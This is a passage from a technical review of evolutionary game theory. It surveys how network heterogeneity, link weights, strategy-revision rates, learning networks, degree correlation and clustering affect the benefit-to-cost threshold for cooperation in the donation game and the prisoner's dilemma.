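The exact theory shows where the approximation enters. Let τᵢ be the remeeting time, the expected number of steps before two walks that both start at player i meet again, and let pᵢ be the chance that a walk from i returns on its second step. Allen and colleagues show that

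(b/c)* = (Σπᵢτᵢ − 2) / (Σπᵢτᵢpᵢ − 2), with Σπᵢ²τᵢ = 1.

If every player has the same remeeting time, that time is N/η by the second equation, and the first equation becomes the formula above. On a regular network, all remeeting times equal N and the formula is exact. In the row of four players, the remeeting times are about 3.1 at the ends and 3.7 in the middle, compared with N/η = 3.6. The errors cancel here, so the approximation also gives 4.

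Wang and colleagues compared their approximation with the exact solution on networks of 10 to 100 players whose link weights varied randomly. The approximation was within about 5% of the exact solution overall, but was less reliable on the smallest networks. They also simulated the donation game on four kinds of network with 100 players, an average degree of about 4 and equal link weights, running each case two million times. The threshold rose with η, from random regular to small-world, Erdős-Rényi and scale-free networks. For a karate club's friendship network, with 34 members and 77 links, their formula gives a threshold of 7.35. With η set to 1 and the same size and density, it would give 5.8.

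The ranking of networks depends on links of equal strength, since Wang and colleagues found that weakening the links between hubs can reverse it.

### The star, and thresholds below zero

The denominator of the formula is zero when η reaches N/(2⟨k⟩), as it does for a star. A star with 100 players has N/⟨k⟩ = 100/1.98 = 50.5 and 2η = 50.5, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

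The exact theory gives the same result. A walk on a star alternates between the hub and the outer players, so a three-step walk ends in the same kind of place as a one-step walk, and t₃ = t₁. In the game, if the hub gives up its strategy, the outer players compete to replace it. They all receive the same benefit from the hub, but the cooperators among them have also paid c. If an outer player gives up its strategy, it can copy only the hub, whatever the hub earns, so the high income that helped cooperating hubs under proportional imitation does not help here.

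A few extra links can change this. For stars with many outer players, Allen and colleagues calculated a threshold of 5/2 when a link joins the hubs of two stars, and 3 when it joins two outer players. If m stars have their hubs all linked to one another, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which approaches 3/2 as m grows. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018) derives the same limit. These networks have an average degree of about 2, and the paper notes that thresholds below the average degree are very rare.

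The approximate formula is also inaccurate for joined stars. It gives a threshold of 3 for two stars joined at their hubs, where the exact value is 2.5, and 2 for many such stars, where the exact value is 1.5. The error arises because an outer player and its hub have very different remeeting times.

If the denominator is negative, so is the threshold, as in the bottom right cell of the table. Then the condition −ct₂ + b(t₃ − t₁) > 0 cannot hold for any positive b and c. It can hold if b is negative, meaning that players harm their neighbours at a cost to themselves. Biologists call this spite, and selection favours it when b/c is below the negative threshold.

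In a complete network of N players, the threshold is −(N − 1). A player who harms everyone else lowers each rival's average payoff by |b|/(N − 1), and gains an advantage over its rivals only if this loss is larger than its own cost c. On a network of 100 players, the total harm must therefore be more than 99 times the cost.

Negative thresholds are common. Allen and colleagues calculated exact thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, drawn from ten models. Only 71% had a positive threshold, which was always larger than the network's average degree. As the average degree rose, cooperation became harder and eventually impossible. The degrees alone do not determine the threshold, since some networks of six players have identical lists of degrees, and therefore the same η, but different thresholds.

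### Konno's condition

Konno had earlier reached a much less favourable condition for unequal networks:

b/c > ⟨k_nn⟩,

where ⟨k_nn⟩ is the average degree of a neighbour. On a network where the degrees of neighbours are uncorrelated, this is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, or η⟨k⟩. With ⟨k⟩ = 4 and η = 2.07, the condition requires a ratio above 8.3, compared with 4.60 from the formula of Wang and colleagues.

The derivation extends the argument for regular networks. The players competing to fill a vacant site are neighbours of that site, so their average degree is ⟨k_nn⟩ rather than ⟨k⟩. Konno treats every competitor as if it had this many neighbours. A cooperating competitor still has one extra cooperating neighbour, but it now pays c for each of ⟨k_nn⟩ neighbours. For Erdős-Rényi networks, the threshold is only ⟨k⟩ + 1. For an infinite scale-free network with γ between 2 and 3, ⟨k_nn⟩ is infinite, so no finite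 benefit would be enough. Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, still give Konno's condition as the extension of b/c > k to networks with unequal degrees.

The two formulas also differ in how the threshold depends on population size, N. On scale-free networks, η grows with N, so Konno's threshold rises as the population grows. Konno therefore concluded that small scale-free populations can support cooperation more easily than large ones. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, the growth of η matters little, because η grows more slowly than N when γ is above 2. The threshold of an infinite scale-free network is then ⟨k⟩, the same as for a regular network.

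Konno adds up payoffs, while Wang and colleagues average them. Within Konno's derivation, this difference cannot explain the gap, because all competitors have the same degree. Dividing their payoffs by that degree turns b > c⟨k_nn⟩ into b/⟨k_nn⟩ > c, which is the same condition.

Most of the gap comes from replacing each neighbour's degree with the average. A player and its neighbour come to share a strategy only if one copies the other, and a neighbour with degree k chooses the player with probability 1/k. If a player has two neighbours, with degrees 2 and 98, the average chance of being chosen is (1/2 + 1/98)/2, or about 0.26. Replacing both degrees with their average of 50 gives only 0.02. Hubs greatly raise the average degree of neighbours, but neighbours with few links are still just as likely to choose the player back. Averaged over all links, the chance is 1/⟨k⟩ however unequal the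 degrees are, and this is the R₂ in the formula of Wang and colleagues.

Konno's simulations used only mildly unequal networks, so they do not settle which formula is correct. The random networks had 600 or 700 players and average degrees of 6, 10 and 14, and the observed thresholds were close to ⟨k_nn⟩. But at an average degree of 10 and N = 600, Konno's condition predicts 11 and the other formula predicts 10.3, which is only a small difference. The scale-free networks had a power-law exponent of 7.5, so they had no large hubs.

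In exact calculations, Allen and colleagues found ⟨k_nn⟩ a reasonable approximation for many of their random networks, but thresholds varied considerably among networks with the same ⟨k_nn⟩. Both they and Wang and colleagues used average payoffs. If the accuracy Wang and colleagues report holds for their scale-free network, its exact threshold is close to 4.6, a little over half of Konno's value. Konno's claim that cooperation is impossible on an infinite scale-free network therefore rests only on the approximation.

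### Goods that cost the same however many people benefit

In the donation game with accumulated payoffs, a cooperator with 20 neighbours pays 20 times c. Many kinds of help do not work like this. Someone who maintains a park does the same work however many neighbours enjoy it. McAvoy and colleagues let the cost and the benefit each be either proportional to the number of neighbours (p) or fixed (f). They calculated thresholds for several kinds of network, including a coauthorship network of 379 scientists. For that network they used imitation updating, in which a player weighs its own payoff against those of all its neighbours and may keep its strategy:

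| Type of good | Total cost to a helper with k neighbours | Benefit to each neighbour | Threshold b/c on the coauthorship network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pp (the donation game with accumulated payoffs) | kc | b | 7.21 |
| ff (a fixed amount shared out, such as one blood donation) | c | b/k | 2.57 |
| pf (a public space, or open-source software) | c | b | 0.85 |

The three types are different games on an unequal network, although they differ only in the scale of b and c on a regular one. A threshold below 1 is not so strange for a pf-good, because the benefit is counted once for each neighbour. With an average degree of ⟨k⟩, such a good adds to total wealth whenever b/c exceeds 1/⟨k⟩.

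An ff-good also differs from averaging payoffs, although both involve dividing by degree. It concentrates benefits on hubs, while averaging directs them away. In the earlier star with 20 outer players, b = 3 and c = 1, averaging cut the hub's gain from an outer player's help to 0.15. With an ff-good, the hub gains the full 3, and each outer player gains only 0.15 from the hub, which splits its contribution 20 ways. This concentration fits the finding by Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos that cooperators do far better on scale-free networks when each divides one fixed amount among its neighbours.

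Heterogeneity does not raise the threshold under every updating rule. Under pairwise comparison, regular networks never favour helpers, whatever the type of good, so only heterogeneous networks can. For pp-goods, the threshold on such networks is always above 1. For the other two types it can be below 1, and for ff-goods this means that selection can favour helpers who cost the population more than they provide. McAvoy and colleagues generated a million preferential-attachment networks of 100 players, with each newcomer making one link, and the thresholds for ff-goods were often below 1.

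A star of 500 players with b = 0.1 and c = 1 shows how this can happen. The first helper, an outer player, loses 1 and gives the hub 0.1. By chance, the hub may copy it, and a few other outer players may then copy the hub. Once 11 outer players are helping, the hub earns 11 × 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, more than any of them, and selection begins to favour the spread of helping. When everyone helps, the hub earns 48.9 and each outer player loses about 1. A single outer player who stops helping does better than the other outer players but far worse than the hub, so the hub is very unlikely to copy it. The other outer players can copy only the hub.

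McAvoy and colleagues calculated that, when selection is of intermediate strength and new strategies rarely appear, this population spends up to 64% of its time with everyone helping.

Under death-birth updating, selection never favours helpers on the same star. McAvoy and colleagues also studied a "rich club", in which six central players are linked to everyone and the outer players only to those six. As the number of outer players grows, the threshold for pp-goods under pairwise comparison approaches 23, while the thresholds for ff- and pf-goods fall towards 0. Under death-birth updating, only the threshold for ff-goods stays positive, and selection can favour spite with pp- and pf-goods.

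In the model of *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, heterogeneity eases the condition for cooperation under both weak and strong selection when mutations (random changes of strategy) are rare. When mutations are frequent, heterogeneous networks do not favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at any strength of selection.

Even when helpers spread and total wealth rises, many players may be worse off. On the coauthorship network at the threshold for ff-goods, 75 of the 379 scientists would earn less if everyone helped than if nobody did. Everyone gains only once b/c reaches 34. McAvoy and colleagues considered a remedy in which each helper puts a fraction θ of the benefit into a pool that the whole population shares equally. This raises the threshold by a factor of 1/(1 − θ). On a star of 100 players with b = 2 and c = 1, the outer players stop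 losing when θ is about one half, which doubles the benefit needed for helpers to spread.

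## What lets unequal networks favour cooperation under weak selection?

The models in which unequal networks have a higher threshold assume that all links are equally strong, that all players revise their strategies equally often, that players ignore their own results, and that they learn from exactly the neighbours they play with. Since 2024, researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time and found arrangements that lower the threshold on unequal networks. They kept the donation game, average payoffs and weak selection, and in most cases death-birth updating.

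### Weaker links between hubs

Wang and colleagues, whose formula shows how η raises the threshold, also tried links of unequal weight. Players joined by a heavier link play each other more often and are more likely to copy each other. The weight of a link between players with kᵢ and kⱼ neighbours was proportional to 1/(kᵢkⱼ), so a link between two players with two neighbours each is 100 times as heavy as a link between two hubs with 20 neighbours each.

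On a weighted network, the threshold formula becomes

(b/c)* = (N − 2η) / (N·R₂ − 2η),

where η now measures the inequality of the players' total link weights, and R₂ is again the probability that a random walk returns on its second step. With equal weights R₂ is always 1/⟨k⟩, but unequal weights can raise it. A walk crosses heavy links more often, and it comes straight back with a probability equal to the link's share of the total weight at the far end. R₂ therefore rises when the heaviest links join players who have few other links. In the game, the player who receives most of a cooperator's help is then also likely to copy that cooperator.

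For the row of four players, the threshold is 4 when all links have equal weight. The new rule gives the two end links weight 1/2 and the middle link weight 1/4. R₂ then rises from 0.67 to 0.73, η falls from 1.11 to 1.04, and the threshold drops to 2.25. The exact method of Allen and colleagues also gives 2.25.

When Wang and colleagues repeated their simulations with weights on the four kinds of network with 100 players, the ranking reversed. The scale-free network had the lowest threshold, and the random regular network, which the weights do not change, had the highest. On the scale-free network, η fell from 2.07 to 1.28. By itself, this would have lowered the threshold only from 4.60 to 4.34, still above the regular network's 4.26, so the higher return probability must explain why the scale-free network's threshold fell below the regular network's.

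For the karate club, the calculated threshold fell from 7.35 to 3.68, below the club's average degree of about 4.5. In 10,000 simulations of the club by Wang and colleagues, pairs of cooperators formed most often on links between members with few friends and seldom on links between hubs, and the new weights strengthened this pattern.

The formula gave similar results for 30,517 artificial networks of 100 players. The share with a positive threshold, meaning they can support cooperation, rose from 79% to 87%. In the public goods game, the share that favoured cooperation rose from 42% to 76%. The thresholds for both games also fell on all 13 real networks tested, with the largest drop in a network of emails from the US Democratic National Committee. These figures are all approximate, and when link weights followed a power law, the formula's predictions differed from the simulated results by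 about 10% on regular and small-world networks.

*Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that weighted links can favour cooperation even under birth-death updating, where regular networks with equal links never do. On any network with at least six players and a path that visits them all, for any b/c above 1, weights can be chosen so that selection favours cooperation. Suitable weights create two players whom their neighbours very rarely replace. Each spreads its strategy to a few followers, and the two groups then compete as units. A group of cooperators earns close to b − c per member, and a group of defectors earns close to 0. However, bringing the threshold close to 1 requires some links to be enormously heavier than others.

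### Hubs that rarely change strategy

Players can also be hard to convert because they rarely revise their strategies. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, gave each player i its own revision rate λᵢ. A player who revises copies a neighbour as in death-birth updating. If λᵢ = 1/kᵢ, where kᵢ is the player's number of neighbours, a hub with 50 neighbours revises one-fiftieth as often as a player with one neighbour.

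They simulated a lattice and small-world, Erdős-Rényi and scale-free networks with about 100 players and an average degree of 6, running each case 10 million times. When everyone revised equally often, the lattice had the lowest threshold for cooperation and the scale-free network the highest. When a player with k neighbours revised at rate λ = 1/k, the order was reversed, and the scale-free network's threshold fell below the average degree. The effect grew when the rate fell more steeply with degree, as 1/k² or 1/k³. With λ = k, so that hubs revised most often, the scale-free network's threshold was even higher than with equal rates.

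On a star network, a hub that revises slowly has time to surround itself with cooperators. Suppose a hub with 50 outer neighbours has just become a cooperator and all its neighbours defect. Each outer player copies the hub at its next revision. If outer players revise once per round on average, it takes about 4.5 rounds for all 50 to do so. By then, a hub that also revises once per round will have revised about 4.5 times, at first almost always copying a defector. A hub with a rate of 1/50 will have revised only 0.09 times on average, and one with a rate of 50 about 225 times.

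A defecting hub also keeps its strategy longer, but its payoff falls as its neighbours copy it, so it is less likely to spread defection to a cooperating hub.

Meng and colleagues connect this to the argument about rivals two steps apart, in which a cooperating rival has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defecting rival has. If the cooperating rival has Q more instead, cooperation does better when b/c > ⟨k⟩/Q. They found that Q is above 1 when λ = 1/k and below 1 when λ = k. At an average degree of 6, a Q of 1.5 would lower the threshold from 6 to 4.

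Their approximation for large unequal networks can be written as

(b/c)* ≈ ⟨k⟩ + η⟨k⟩²D / (⟨k⟩ζ − [(η − 1)⟨k⟩ + η]D),

where ζ is a positive number that depends on the rates. D is a positive constant times the sum, over all links, of

(kᵢ − kⱼ)(λᵢ − λⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

The threshold is below ⟨k⟩ when the better-connected player on each link revises less often, which makes D negative, and above ⟨k⟩ when that player revises more often, which makes D positive. Each link contributes −(kᵢ − kⱼ)²/(kᵢ + kⱼ) to D when λ = 1/k, and the same amount with a plus sign when λ = k. The size of this contribution is about 34 for a link between players with 40 and 2 neighbours and zero for a link between players of equal degree, so the rates matter much more on unequal networks. On regular networks the formula gives ⟨k⟩ for any set of rates.

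Meng and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, OptUpRat, that searches for the rates that minimise the threshold on a given network. It lowered the rates of players with many neighbours and generally raised those of players with few. Even on a lattice, it found rates slightly better than equal ones, although the formula does not capture this difference.

The result may help explain why the two research traditions disagree. Under proportional imitation, the constant U₀ makes hubs slow to switch, much as a low revision rate does. Meng and colleagues also ran death-birth updating with equal rates but measured the long-run share of cooperators, as the simulation tradition does. Unequal networks still had less cooperation than equal ones. This suggests that the disagreement comes more from the copying rule than from the measure of success.

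### Hubs that rely on their own results

Under death-birth updating, a player always gives up its strategy. Wang instead lets player i give weight θᵢ to its own strategy and payoff, and 1 − θᵢ to sᵢ randomly chosen neighbours. Under weak selection, the player keeps its strategy with probability about θᵢ. Death-birth updating is the case where θᵢ = 0 for every player and everyone consults all their neighbours.

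If every player has the same positive θ, cooperation becomes harder because a cooperator also competes with the neighbours it helps, as it does under pairwise comparison. For a regular network of 100 players who each have four neighbours and consult all of them, Wang's formula gives a threshold of 4.26 at θ = 0, 6.56 at θ = 0.2 and 14.1 at θ = 0.5. *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (2023) reports the same tendency and finds that no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation once θ exceeds 1 − 2k/N, which is 0.92 for this network.

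Wang compared different ways of distributing the same values of θ among the players. On scale-free networks, when the average θ was fairly high, the threshold was lowest if hubs had the largest values and highest if they had the smallest. When the average was low, giving hubs the smallest values was slightly better. On regular networks, the distribution made no difference.

The effect of hubs' θ also varies. When Wang raised θ for hubs and held it constant for players with few neighbours, the threshold first rose and then fell. Very self-reliant hubs brought the threshold below its value for hubs with θ = 0 only if the other players already gave substantial weight to their own results. Making hubs a little more self-reliant could therefore hinder cooperation.

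The number of neighbours a player consults, s, affects the competition between rivals two steps apart. A player who consults only one neighbour does not compare neighbours, so they do not compete with each other. For a player with k neighbours, the strength of this competition, relative to when the player consults all of them, is k(s − 1)/(s(k − 1)). With ten neighbours, that is 0 when s = 1, 0.56 when s = 2, 0.89 when s = 5 and 1 when s = 10, so most of the increase comes from the first few extra neighbours.

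Wang found that, for a fixed total amount of consultation, cooperation on scale-free networks does best when hubs consult more neighbours than other players do. The differences between players that work best are small when θ is large and larger when θ is 0. These comparisons are between arrangements on the same network, so they do not by themselves show that an unequal network would favour cooperation more than a regular one.

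Wang tested the idea on data from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. The network linked 464,853 people who had collaborated in the week before 12 February 2025, through nearly two million links. Hubs were the 5% with the most collaborators, and 23,243 of them could be analysed. Cooperation meant contributing work to projects owned by others on that day. Wang estimated a hub's θ from how consistently it behaved across different owners' projects and how often it rejected outsiders' code. A hub's s was the number of its collaborators whose work it had starred or reviewed that day. The average rate of cooperation among a hub's collaborators was as follows:

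| | Hubs with low θ | Hubs with high θ |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted no collaborators (s = 0) | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Consulted at least one (s > 0) | 0.444 | 0.544 |

As θ increased, cooperation fell and then rose, as in the model. Wang then compared hubs working under the same project owner, controlling for their number of collaborators and recent activity. Hubs with higher θ still had more cooperative collaborators, but the effect of s was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. A three-day window gave the same result.

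The data fit the prediction about θ, but they cannot show that self-reliant hubs cause cooperation. Programmers may prefer to contribute to projects whose maintainers are consistent and selective. The association with s may also result partly from how the measure is defined, since a hub can review a collaborator's code only if the collaborator has submitted some. The data also do not show what contributors gain, whether they copy each other, or how unequal networks differ from equal ones.

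### Learning from some neighbours and playing with others

Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, separated the interaction network, on which people play, from the learning network, which determines whom they can copy. Every learning link was also an interaction link, but an interaction link was not always a learning link.

They first kept the interaction network fixed, as a lattice on which each player had eight neighbours. The threshold was 20.44 whether players could learn from all eight neighbours, only six or only four. (The formula for regular networks gives this figure for 25 players, so the lattice was very dense for its size.) Giving some players more learning links than others lowered the threshold, even though the average stayed at six or four, and greater inequality lowered it further.

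Zhao and colleagues trace this to the probability R that a step on one network followed by a step on the other leads back to the start. Their approximation is

(b/c)* ≈ (τ − 1) / ((τ + 1)R − 2),

where τ is the average coalescence time on the learning network. If the two networks are identical, R is simply R₂, the quantity that degree-inverse weights increase.

When every player has d game partners, their expression for R reduces to

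R = (1 + the average of kᵢ/kⱼ) / 2d,

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the numbers of learning links at the two ends of a learning link, and the average covers every link in both directions. If all players have the same number of learning links, every ratio is 1 and R = 1/d, however many links that is. A link between players with two and eight learning links has ratios of 1/4 and 4, which average 2.125. Any inequality between linked players therefore raises R. A player with many learning links passes its strategy to many others, while a neighbour with few has hardly anyone else to copy.

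On a regular network of 100 players with six game partners each, the threshold is 6.68. If the average ratio rose to 1.4, R would rise from 0.167 to 0.2, and with τ unchanged the threshold would drop to about 5.4.

When the interaction network is unequal, the best arrangement gives the players with the most game partners the fewest learning links. This does not necessarily contradict Wang's finding that hubs should consult more neighbours, because learning works differently in the two models. Here a learning link works in both directions, so a hub that loses learning links also has fewer players copying it. In Wang's model, the number of neighbours a hub consults does not affect how many consult the hub.

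A sparse and unequal learning network can split into separate pieces, and cooperation then cannot spread beyond the piece where it began. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by changing the learning network every so often, so that the pieces join up over time. They built sequences of networks from records of face-to-face contact in an office, a high school and a village, in which people could learn only from those they had met within the current time window. Thresholds were lower than when people could always learn from all their contacts, and shorter windows lowered them more.

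The timing of games can also matter. Meng, McAvoy and Li (2024), in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, had games played on the links of a 20-player BA network in turn. When the oldest links came first, so that the hubs played early, the threshold was just under 20. Reversing the order lowered it markedly. Early games matter more because the first few rounds largely determine whose strategy survives. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, also report that degree heterogeneity can promote cooperation on networks that change over time.

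### Common features and plausibility

Degree-inverse weights and unequal learning links both make those who benefit from a cooperator more likely to copy it. When individuals revise their strategies slowly or rely on their own results, a hub can keep its strategy while its neighbours adopt it. Both effects give cooperators more cooperating neighbours than their rivals have, which meets the condition in the argument about rivals two steps apart.

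Degree-inverse weights reduce the influence of hubs, but slow revision by hubs increases it, so reduced hub influence is not the common factor. Under Meng and colleagues' rule without selection, a player's chance of spreading its strategy to everyone is proportional to k/λ, its degree divided by its revision rate. In the star of 100 players, setting λ = 1/k raises the hub's chance from 50% to 99%.

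On a single star, none of these three changes makes selection favour cooperation, however large the benefit. The star's links all have the same degree-inverse weight, removing any learning link would cut off a player, and cooperating outer players are worse off than defecting ones no matter how rarely the hub revises. The changes can help only where a cooperating group's neighbours include players outside it.

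Degree-inverse weights would arise if each person picked one contact at random at every moment and two people interacted only when they picked each other, which happens with probability 1/(kᵢkⱼ). People with limited time have less of it for each contact when they have more contacts. But a hub's links could also be strong because they are valuable, and Wang and colleagues assigned the weights on the real networks rather than measuring them, so their results do not show that real ties follow this pattern.

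The evidence for slow-revising hubs is weaker still. Meng and colleagues cite studies showing that people differ in how fast they process information and make decisions, but these differences have no known connection to how many contacts a person has. They also propose setting the revision rates of autonomous machines, which avoids the problem because a designer can choose the rates. For the learning network, the contact records show who met whom and when, but not whose behaviour people noticed or copied.

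## How much degree heterogeneity is best, and does it matter how hubs are linked?

Most comparisons on fixed networks are between a regular or random network and a Barabási-Albert (BA) network. They do not show whether cooperation would keep rising on networks with more unequal degrees than a BA network, or whether two networks with the same degree sequence support the same level of cooperation.

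### Changing the number of hubs

Fu, Liu and Wang, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*, built networks whose inequality depends on a single number. They placed 2,001 players on a ring and linked each to the two nearest players on either side. They then picked some players at random as hubs and added 1,000 shortcuts, each from a random player to a random hub. The average degree is about 5 however many hubs there are, but the fewer the hubs, the more shortcuts each one receives. The construction gives roughly these values:

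| Number of hubs | Typical degree of a hub | η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 21 |
| 41 | 29 | 1.5 |
| 2,001 (everyone) | 5 | 1.04 |

The players used proportional imitation and accumulated payoffs in the weak prisoner's dilemma, and half of them began as cooperators. Cooperation was highest when a small fraction of the players were hubs. It was lower with a single hub, and at high b it almost died out when the shortcuts were spread over all players, because there were then no real hubs and the shortcuts only helped defection spread around the ring.

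A single hub does badly because it has no other hub to copy. If b = 1.5 and the hub defects, it earns at least 4.5 when three or more of its neighbours cooperate. None of them can earn more than 4, so the hub never switches to cooperation. If only one of its 1,004 neighbours still cooperates, and that neighbour earns 4 from cooperators on the ring, the hub earns 1.5. In each round, the hub has a 1 in 1,004 chance of comparing itself with this neighbour, which it then copies with probability (4 − 1.5)/(1,004 × 1.5), or about 0.17%. The hub would take about 600,000 rounds on average to switch, and the simulations lasted 12,000.

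With 41 hubs, about 20 of the shortcuts join two hubs. After a defecting hub's neighbours have copied its defection, a cooperating hub linked to it can lead it to return to cooperation, as in the earlier two-hub example.

Cooperation still peaked at an intermediate number of hubs when Fu and colleagues added 800 or 1,200 shortcuts instead of 1,000. Starting with 20%, 50% or 80% cooperators made almost no difference when there were 41 hubs. But when players compared average payoffs, the number of hubs hardly mattered. Even the best of these networks had less cooperation than a BA network, so the peak is not evidence that BA networks are too unequal.

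### Networks more unequal than a BA network

Poncela and colleagues built a series of networks running from Erdős-Rényi to BA, and cooperation rose all the way to the BA end. Larger networks with the same average degree also had more cooperation, because they had larger hubs. The series stopped at the BA network, so it did not include more heterogeneous networks.

Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, went further. Their networks grew to 1,000 players with an average degree of 4. Each newcomer linked to two existing players, and a parameter α set how strongly it favoured older ones. In a very large network of this kind, the degrees follow a power law with exponent

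γ = (1 + α)/α.

At α = 0.5 this gives γ = 3, the exponent of a BA network. The largest α they used, 1.25, gives γ = 1.8 and far larger hubs.

They set T = λ, S = 1 − λ, R = 1 and P = 0, which gives a donation game with b/c = λ/(λ − 1), so λ = 1.25 corresponds to a benefit five times the cost. Players accumulated payoffs and used the same copying rule as in Kleineberg's model, copying a neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the neighbour earns. At β = 0.3, a player copies a neighbour that earns 1 more 57% of the time and one that earns 10 more 95% of the time. High-earning hubs therefore still have a strong influence, unlike under weak selection.

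Half the players began as cooperators. Because one strategy usually took over, the average share of cooperators over 10,000 runs approximates the chance that cooperators win. At β = 0.3, cooperators won nearly every run over the widest range of λ when α was between 0.6 and 0.9. These values correspond to γ between about 2.7 and 2.1, so the best networks had more unequal degrees than a BA network. This may be why Poncela and colleagues saw no peak, although they also used a milder game and a different copying rule.

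Networks with too little degree inequality could not support cooperation in the harsher dilemmas, while those with too much supported it unreliably. As α rose above the optimum, cooperators could win over a wider range of λ but were certain to win over a narrower one. The extra inequality therefore helps if cooperation only has to be possible, but hurts if it has to be reliable.

Pinheiro and Hartmann traced the uncertainty to the hubs' starting strategies. They grouped players by degree and calculated how closely each group's starting strategies matched the strategy that eventually took over. Where either strategy could win, the match was strong for players whose degree was more than two thirds of the network's maximum, and weak for everyone else. If the outcome depends on a single hub, that hub starts as a defector in half of all runs. With five leading hubs, all five start as defectors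 in only about 3% of runs, and one cooperating hub may convert the others. Even with cooperating hubs, cooperators needed a minimum share of the starting population to win.

Models where hubs earn nothing extra from having many neighbours have no such optimum. Under weak selection with average payoffs, a higher η only raises the threshold for cooperation, so equal degrees are best. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, simulated 10,000 players under stronger selection. Two neighbours who compared payoffs had each played just one game, with a randomly chosen neighbour, so a hub's expected payoff was its average payoff per game. As under weak selection, random regular networks had the most cooperation in the donation game and scale-free networks the least.

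The average degree ⟨k⟩ mattered more than the spread of degrees. Cooperators took over when b/c was above roughly ⟨k⟩ − 1, and this rule was most accurate on regular networks. Iyer and Killingback expected that this threshold could be derived for weak selection. That is hard to reconcile with McAvoy and colleagues' 2019 proof that weak selection never favours cooperation on regular networks when players compare themselves with one neighbour. The threshold therefore describes only these simulations, in which selection was not weak.

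### Degree correlation

Networks with identical degrees can differ in whether hubs link to other hubs or to players with few neighbours. Degree correlation, or assortativity, measures this. It is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link:

r = (⟨kᵢkⱼ⟩ − μ²) / σ².

Here ⟨kᵢkⱼ⟩ is the product of the degrees at the two ends of a link, averaged over all links, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the degrees at the ends of links. In a row of four players, the three links have products of 2, 4 and 2, which average 8/3. The ends of the links have degrees 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so μ = 5/3 and σ² = 2/9. Together these values give r = −0.5. In a star, where every link joins the hub to a player with one neighbour, r = −1.

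Hubs tend to link to one another in assortative networks, where r is positive, and to players with few neighbours in disassortative networks, where r is negative. Iyer and Killingback note that social networks are often assortative, while technological and biological ones are usually disassortative.

*Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* varied r on BA networks of 1,024 players with an average degree of 4, using the link swaps described earlier, which leave every degree unchanged. For each network, S is the sum of kᵢkⱼ over all links divided by the largest sum possible with the same degrees. It lies between 0 and 1, and r rises linearly with it. The networks ranged from S = 0.3 to almost 1.

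In the weak prisoner's dilemma with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, cooperation was highest when S was between about 0.35 and 0.45. It was lowest near S = 1, where hubs link to one another as much as possible. The ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs also peaked at S = 0.4, and most hubs defected at high S. All these networks had the same number of hubs, so the number of hubs cannot explain the difference.

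The researchers blame the direct links between hubs. The two-hub example suggests a further reason. In that example, a defecting hub becomes poor because its neighbours depend on it and copy it. If its neighbours are themselves hubs, they have many other sources of income and are slower to copy it, so the defecting hub can go on exploiting them. The hubs then resemble a regular network of high degree, where defectors tend to earn more than cooperators.

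At the other extreme, hubs with no links between them cannot convert one another, as happens on the chain-like network of Li and colleagues. In the best arrangement, then, hubs would have some links to each other but keep many followers with few neighbours. Two other results fit this idea. Wu, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The different cooperative behaviors on a kind of scale-free networks*, compared scale-free networks with identical degrees in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and concluded that direct links between the best-connected players were crucial. *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (2008) used a lattice with two types of player and added temporary long-range links only among the "distinguished" type. These links helped cooperation most when they were rare, so the effect does not require a scale-free network.

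Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect:

- *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* (2009) found that assortative linking inhibits cooperation.
- *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* cites earlier work on scale-free networks in which linking hubs together also lowered cooperation. Isolating them raised it when the temptation b was very large, but lowered it at moderate b when copying was noisy.
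- *On the effect of memory on the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2022) reports nearly the reverse for scale-free networks, where assortative linking lowered cooperation at small b and raised it at larger b.
- Iyer and Killingback found more cooperation on clearly assortative scale-free networks (r = 0.2) than on those with r near 0.

The last result probably has a different cause from the others. Iyer and Killingback argue that when hubs have no income advantage, players with few neighbours sustain cooperation because they can more easily form groups in which cooperators mostly meet cooperators. Assortative linking keeps these players together and away from the hubs. But with accumulated payoffs, the same linking deprives hubs of followers.

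### Clustering

The clustering coefficient, C, is the proportion of pairs of a player's neighbours who are linked to each other, averaged over all players. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, varied C while keeping γ at 3 and r close to 0. Their networks of 5,000 players grew as BA networks do, except that a newcomer, after making its first link, sometimes closed a triangle by linking to a neighbour of the player it had just chosen. Depending on how often this happened, C ranged from about 0 to 0.65.

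With accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma fell steadily as b increased on networks without clustering. On the most clustered networks, almost everyone cooperated up to b = 2, but cooperation collapsed between b = 2 and b = 2.5. Networks with little clustering kept some cooperators at higher values of b.

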